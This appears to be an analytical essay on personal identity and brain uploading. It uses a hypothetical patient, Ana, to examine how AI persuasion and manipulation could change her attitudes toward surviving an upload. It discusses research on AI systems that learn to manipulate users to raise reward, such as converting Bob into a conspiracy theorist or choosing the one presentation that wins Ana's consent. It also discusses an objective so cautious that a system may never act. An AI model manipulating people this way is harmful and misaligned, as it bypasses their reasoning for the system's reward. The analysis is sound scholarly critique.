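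Persuasion looks much weaker in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and studied 3,160 people who used it. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks this had moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. Those effects would shift a hypothetical vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40 per cent of the targeted users never encountered the covert arguments.

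That is somewhat reassuring about attempts to change a whole community's attitudes through everyday chatbots, but less so about Ana, who will bring up the subject herself and may talk about nothing else.

The effect of the AI conversations also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later. But if only Ana's attitudes during the scan count, her new ones don't need to outlast the scan, and the clinic could scan her the same afternoon. The upload might then lose those attitudes over the following months and come to believe that Ana had died.

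These figures don't show how easily a chatbot could change Ana's mind. The experiments measured agreement with statements about policies, which is very different from looking forward to a future one used to dread. They therefore bear more directly on Kovacs's theory, on which beliefs help settle survival, than on conativism, on which anticipation does. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and few people know much about uploading.

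### Systems that learn to change people

An AI system could learn to manipulate people even if nobody at the clinic wanted it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. In the paper's model, the world is in some state *s* at each step, and the person is in some cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a* can change both, leading to *s*′ and θ′. She scores what happened with a function R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same event can get a different score once θ has changed.

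In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each new one at +100. If the system's reward is whatever score Bob gives at the time, and it will interact with him for at least three steps, its best policy is to convert him. A clinic's adviser that was rewarded each month for Ana's satisfaction would have the same incentive to get past her early objections.

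Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics can describe a case that looks sinister or one that looks benign. If Bob were a patient with a phobia and the system were his therapist, he might hate the first session and be grateful for the later ones. So we can't tell from Ana's shift from dread to gratitude whether the clinic treated an irrational fear or manipulated her.

### Would ideal reflection undo the manipulation?

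Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's conativist definition requires that caring about a relation be compatible with ideal rationality and relevant knowledge. This requirement could help prevent exploitation, but it only restricts which relations count, regardless of how a person came to care about them. A rational and well-informed person could care about psychological continuity, so Ana's concern for it meets the requirement even if she acquired it because the clinic falsely told her that every philosopher agrees people survive uploading.

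A stricter version would count only the attitudes Ana would have if she reflected ideally and knew all the facts, which would exclude any attitude that depended on the lie. But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say their requirement removes only differences that come from "cognitive error", or from wanting something as a means to a basic desire it doesn't serve. Suppose the clinic tells Ana nothing false. With her permission, it plays her a recording every evening for two weeks, in her own voice, describing a pleasant morning in the computer, until she looks forward to such mornings. She has no false belief for reflection to correct, and she doesn't want the mornings as a means to anything else. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller don't think basic desires can be irrational, so they have no grounds for discounting her new one.

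The condition therefore excludes manipulation only when the manipulation works through a mistake. Conativists could strengthen the condition by requiring that an ideally rational person be unmoved by recordings of this kind. But then they would have to say which basic attitudes a rational person should keep, and conativism was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Where the attitudes came from

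Another defence is to consider the history of an attitude. The philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele argue that how a person came to have a desire helps determine whether it is her own in the sense that matters for self-government. Christman asks whether she would reject the desire if she considered how it had developed, while Mele asks whether the process bypassed her ability to control her own mental life, as brainwashing does.

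AI researchers make a similar distinction. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens people's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which gives them evidence and lets them weigh it. On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or leaves them no worse off.

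Joan came to look forward to being uploaded during ten years of friendship with an upload. She and Ana now have the same attitudes and are about to have the same scan. A condition on history could discount Ana's attitudes and accept Joan's. That is plausible as a rule for whether to act on their consent, because doctors also treat a signature differently if somebody put improper pressure on the patient. But it is a very odd account of survival. Both uploads would wake up equally glad to be there, yet Joan would have survived and Ana would have died because of some recordings. Conativists already accept that one machine can kill Phyllida and spare Martha, but those two care about different things, while Ana and Joan care about the same things.

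The condition is also hard to apply. An upload that the clinic has edited to be content may also be content with having been edited, and would then pass Christman's test. Mele's test would exclude the upload's edited attitudes, but it might also exclude the attitudes of anyone who grew up among teletransporters and never thought about them. A chatbot that makes 37 true claims in 15 minutes falls between persuasion and manipulation, because each claim is a reason but nobody could weigh them all.

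An inspector also couldn't settle the matter by counting the manipulative tactics in a transcript. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used these tactics did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

The history of an attitude is most useful when the clinic has edited the upload. We can learn that history by tracing causes, without first deciding whether Ana's past is the upload's past. If the upload is proud of Ana's teaching, that pride has a history in her life if the scan copied the neurons behind her own pride, but not if a technician added it afterwards. An AI system that knows what happened in the clinic could report which it was.

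### Holding people to what they thought before

A simpler defence is to count only the attitudes Ana held before the clinic got involved. If a notary records on Monday that she regards the scan as death, nothing the clinic later does to her or to the upload can change the verdict.

But nothing else can change the record either. If Ana spent a month reading Parfit and talking to her brother, and decided that her body had never mattered much, the scan would still kill her according to the record. Audrey's six months of effort would have been wasted. It is also unclear how early the record should be made. A clinic that knew about Monday's recording could start its advertising the month before.

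This defence serves what Carroll and colleagues call a person's initial preferences, and they show two ways it can go wrong. The first is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and if he later drifts back to his old self, it will convert him again. The second appears in an example adapted from Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Similarly, a system that followed what Ana wanted on Monday might keep an upload running even if it begged to stop.

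They compare eight objectives a system might have when preferences change, and find that every one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. Five of these objectives matter most for Ana.

| Attitudes the system serves | What it might do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Win her over early and score well from then on | Rewards persuasion |
| Those held at the end | Produce a grateful upload | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
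| Those she had at the start | Hold her to Monday's view | Blocks honest changes of mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Disregard its own influence on her | It gets no credit for helping her understand, and other people's manipulation still counts |
| All those she could come to have | Act only if none of them would judge the result worse than doing nothing | It may never act |

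The last of these is the most cautious. It would stop the system from helping Ana now, even if she wanted the scan and would gain years by her own standard, because if only her body counts, she would lose three weeks of life by being scanned today. If technicians could scan a brain just after death, this objection would disappear, since by the bodily standard she would have nothing left to lose. But she might also come to loathe the idea of a copy living in her house, and that possible attitude would rule out even the later scan.

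Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise this objective for recommending inaction too often. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should limit how they do it. One proposed limit, reflective endorsement, requires that a person, judging by her final preferences, not regret how things went by more than a set amount. On its own, this limit would allow the clinic to edit an upload to be grateful. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift people's preferences, and that second limit would have to protect Ana. But a limit strict enough to stop the clinic might also stop a friend from using the system to change Ana's mind with good arguments.

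*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests judging a system by the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than by how well it satisfies anyone's preferences. This fits Ana's case fairly well, because we can tell that her adviser shouldn't earn a commission from the clinic without knowing which of her attitudes should count.

### Judges whom nobody has altered

Christiano and colleagues propose two further remedies, although they were thinking about AI systems that manage people's long-term future, not about uploading. They worried that it might be easier for a system to make people in the future satisfied than to do what people had asked. Their first remedy is to have someone from a different possible future judge the outcome, instead of the people living in it. If the system honestly answers the judge's questions about what happened, making the inhabitants easy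 to please won't improve the verdict.

So neither the edited upload nor the Ana who has just spent a week with the chatbot should judge whether the clinic treated her well. Instead, the system could predict what Ana would say if she had never contacted the clinic and then learned everything it had done. She might be appalled by the edit and untroubled by the recordings, or the reverse. Unlike Monday's record, this version of Ana could take new information into account.

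The remedy works well for judging the clinic's conduct but less well for judging survival. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have different preferences from anyone in the future she is judging. If the untouched Ana cares about her body and the persuaded Ana cares about her mind, then on private conativism the untouched Ana has no authority over what the persuaded Ana survives. The remedy also needs someone the manipulation hasn't reached. If the clinic has spent twenty years changing a whole country's view of uploads, Ana will have absorbed that view long before she hears of the clinic.

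### A hundred presentations

The other remedy is to compare a person's verdict with those of the other selves she might have become. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone, five years later, to devote his life to making paperclips. He may never find a flaw in his reasoning. But beforehand he had no preference about which advertisement he saw, and in nearly all the futures where he saw a different one, he thinks making paperclips is a bad idea. The comparison reveals the manipulation even if no one understands how it worked.

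Suppose the clinic's system could describe the upload to Ana in 100 ways, and that beforehand she has no reason to prefer any of them. After 95 she would refuse the scan, and after 5 she would accept it. The clinic makes money only if she accepts, so its system shows her one of the five, and she signs the form. An adviser who picked a presentation at random would get her signature 5 per cent of the time, while the clinic's system gets it every time. Her signature is therefore 20 times as likely if someone steered her as if nobody did. If we had thought the two equally likely to begin with, the probability that someone steered her is now

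1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

A system that followed the typical verdict of the 100 possible Anas would refuse on her behalf.

But suppose only four of the five successful presentations rely on tricks, such as imitating the voice of Ana's late mother. Ana has always assumed that an upload would be a kind of recording, which could play back her memories but would not experience anything. The 95 unsuccessful presentations all call it a "file" and do nothing to correct this assumption. The fifth successful one explains that the upload would very probably be conscious, and could learn new things and make new friends. It is the only good explanation in the set, but it fails the comparison along with the tricks. Removing the four presentations that use tricks makes its result worse, because only one of the remaining 96 leads Ana to accept. An honest teacher who had searched for the clearest explanation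 would look just as suspicious as the clinic, since she too would have picked that presentation every time.

Christiano and colleagues recognise this problem. They imagine that slightly changing the air people breathe would slowly drive them mad. Most kinds of air would then cause madness, so anyone who compared many kinds would conclude that madness was the correct result of human reflection. They conclude that the average verdict should count only as a presumption, which other arguments can overcome, such as the argument that a situation closely resembles the conditions to which people are adapted.

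That argument gives Ana limited help, because people aren't adapted to deciding about uploads. But it does favour some ways of deciding over others. People usually reason better when they can take their time and hear from someone who disagrees, and a slow conversation with a few claims is closer to those conditions than a fast one with 37.

The comparison also depends on who chooses the presentations. If the clinic wrote 95 slight variations of its best pitch and added five dull leaflets, Ana would accept after seeing nearly any of them. Someone independent would have to choose the presentations, and would need some idea of what makes two of them really different.

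A better test would follow each presentation by showing Ana the other 99 and explaining how all 100 work. Once she knew that the voice was an imitation, it would probably stop influencing her. The good explanation would still influence her, because learning that the other presentations left out consciousness gives her no reason to disregard it. If her refusals had rested on that one misunderstanding, she might now accept the scan whichever presentation she saw first. Doctors could do much the same for a patient with a brain stimulator by showing her the reasons she gave while it was off.

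This test works when the presentations give Ana different information, but not when they change what she basically cares about. Suppose one presentation describes her body as a coat she has worn for a long time, and she then no longer minds losing it. The system can tell her that the clinic tried 100 descriptions and chose this one because it would persuade her, and she may reply that she understands but still feels the same. Other versions of Ana, who heard the coat description too late for it to affect them, may still refuse the scan. Ana has nothing left to learn, yet the two groups of versions still disagree about whether the scan would kill her. The system can't settle that for her, but it can refuse to let the clinic choose which description she hears first.
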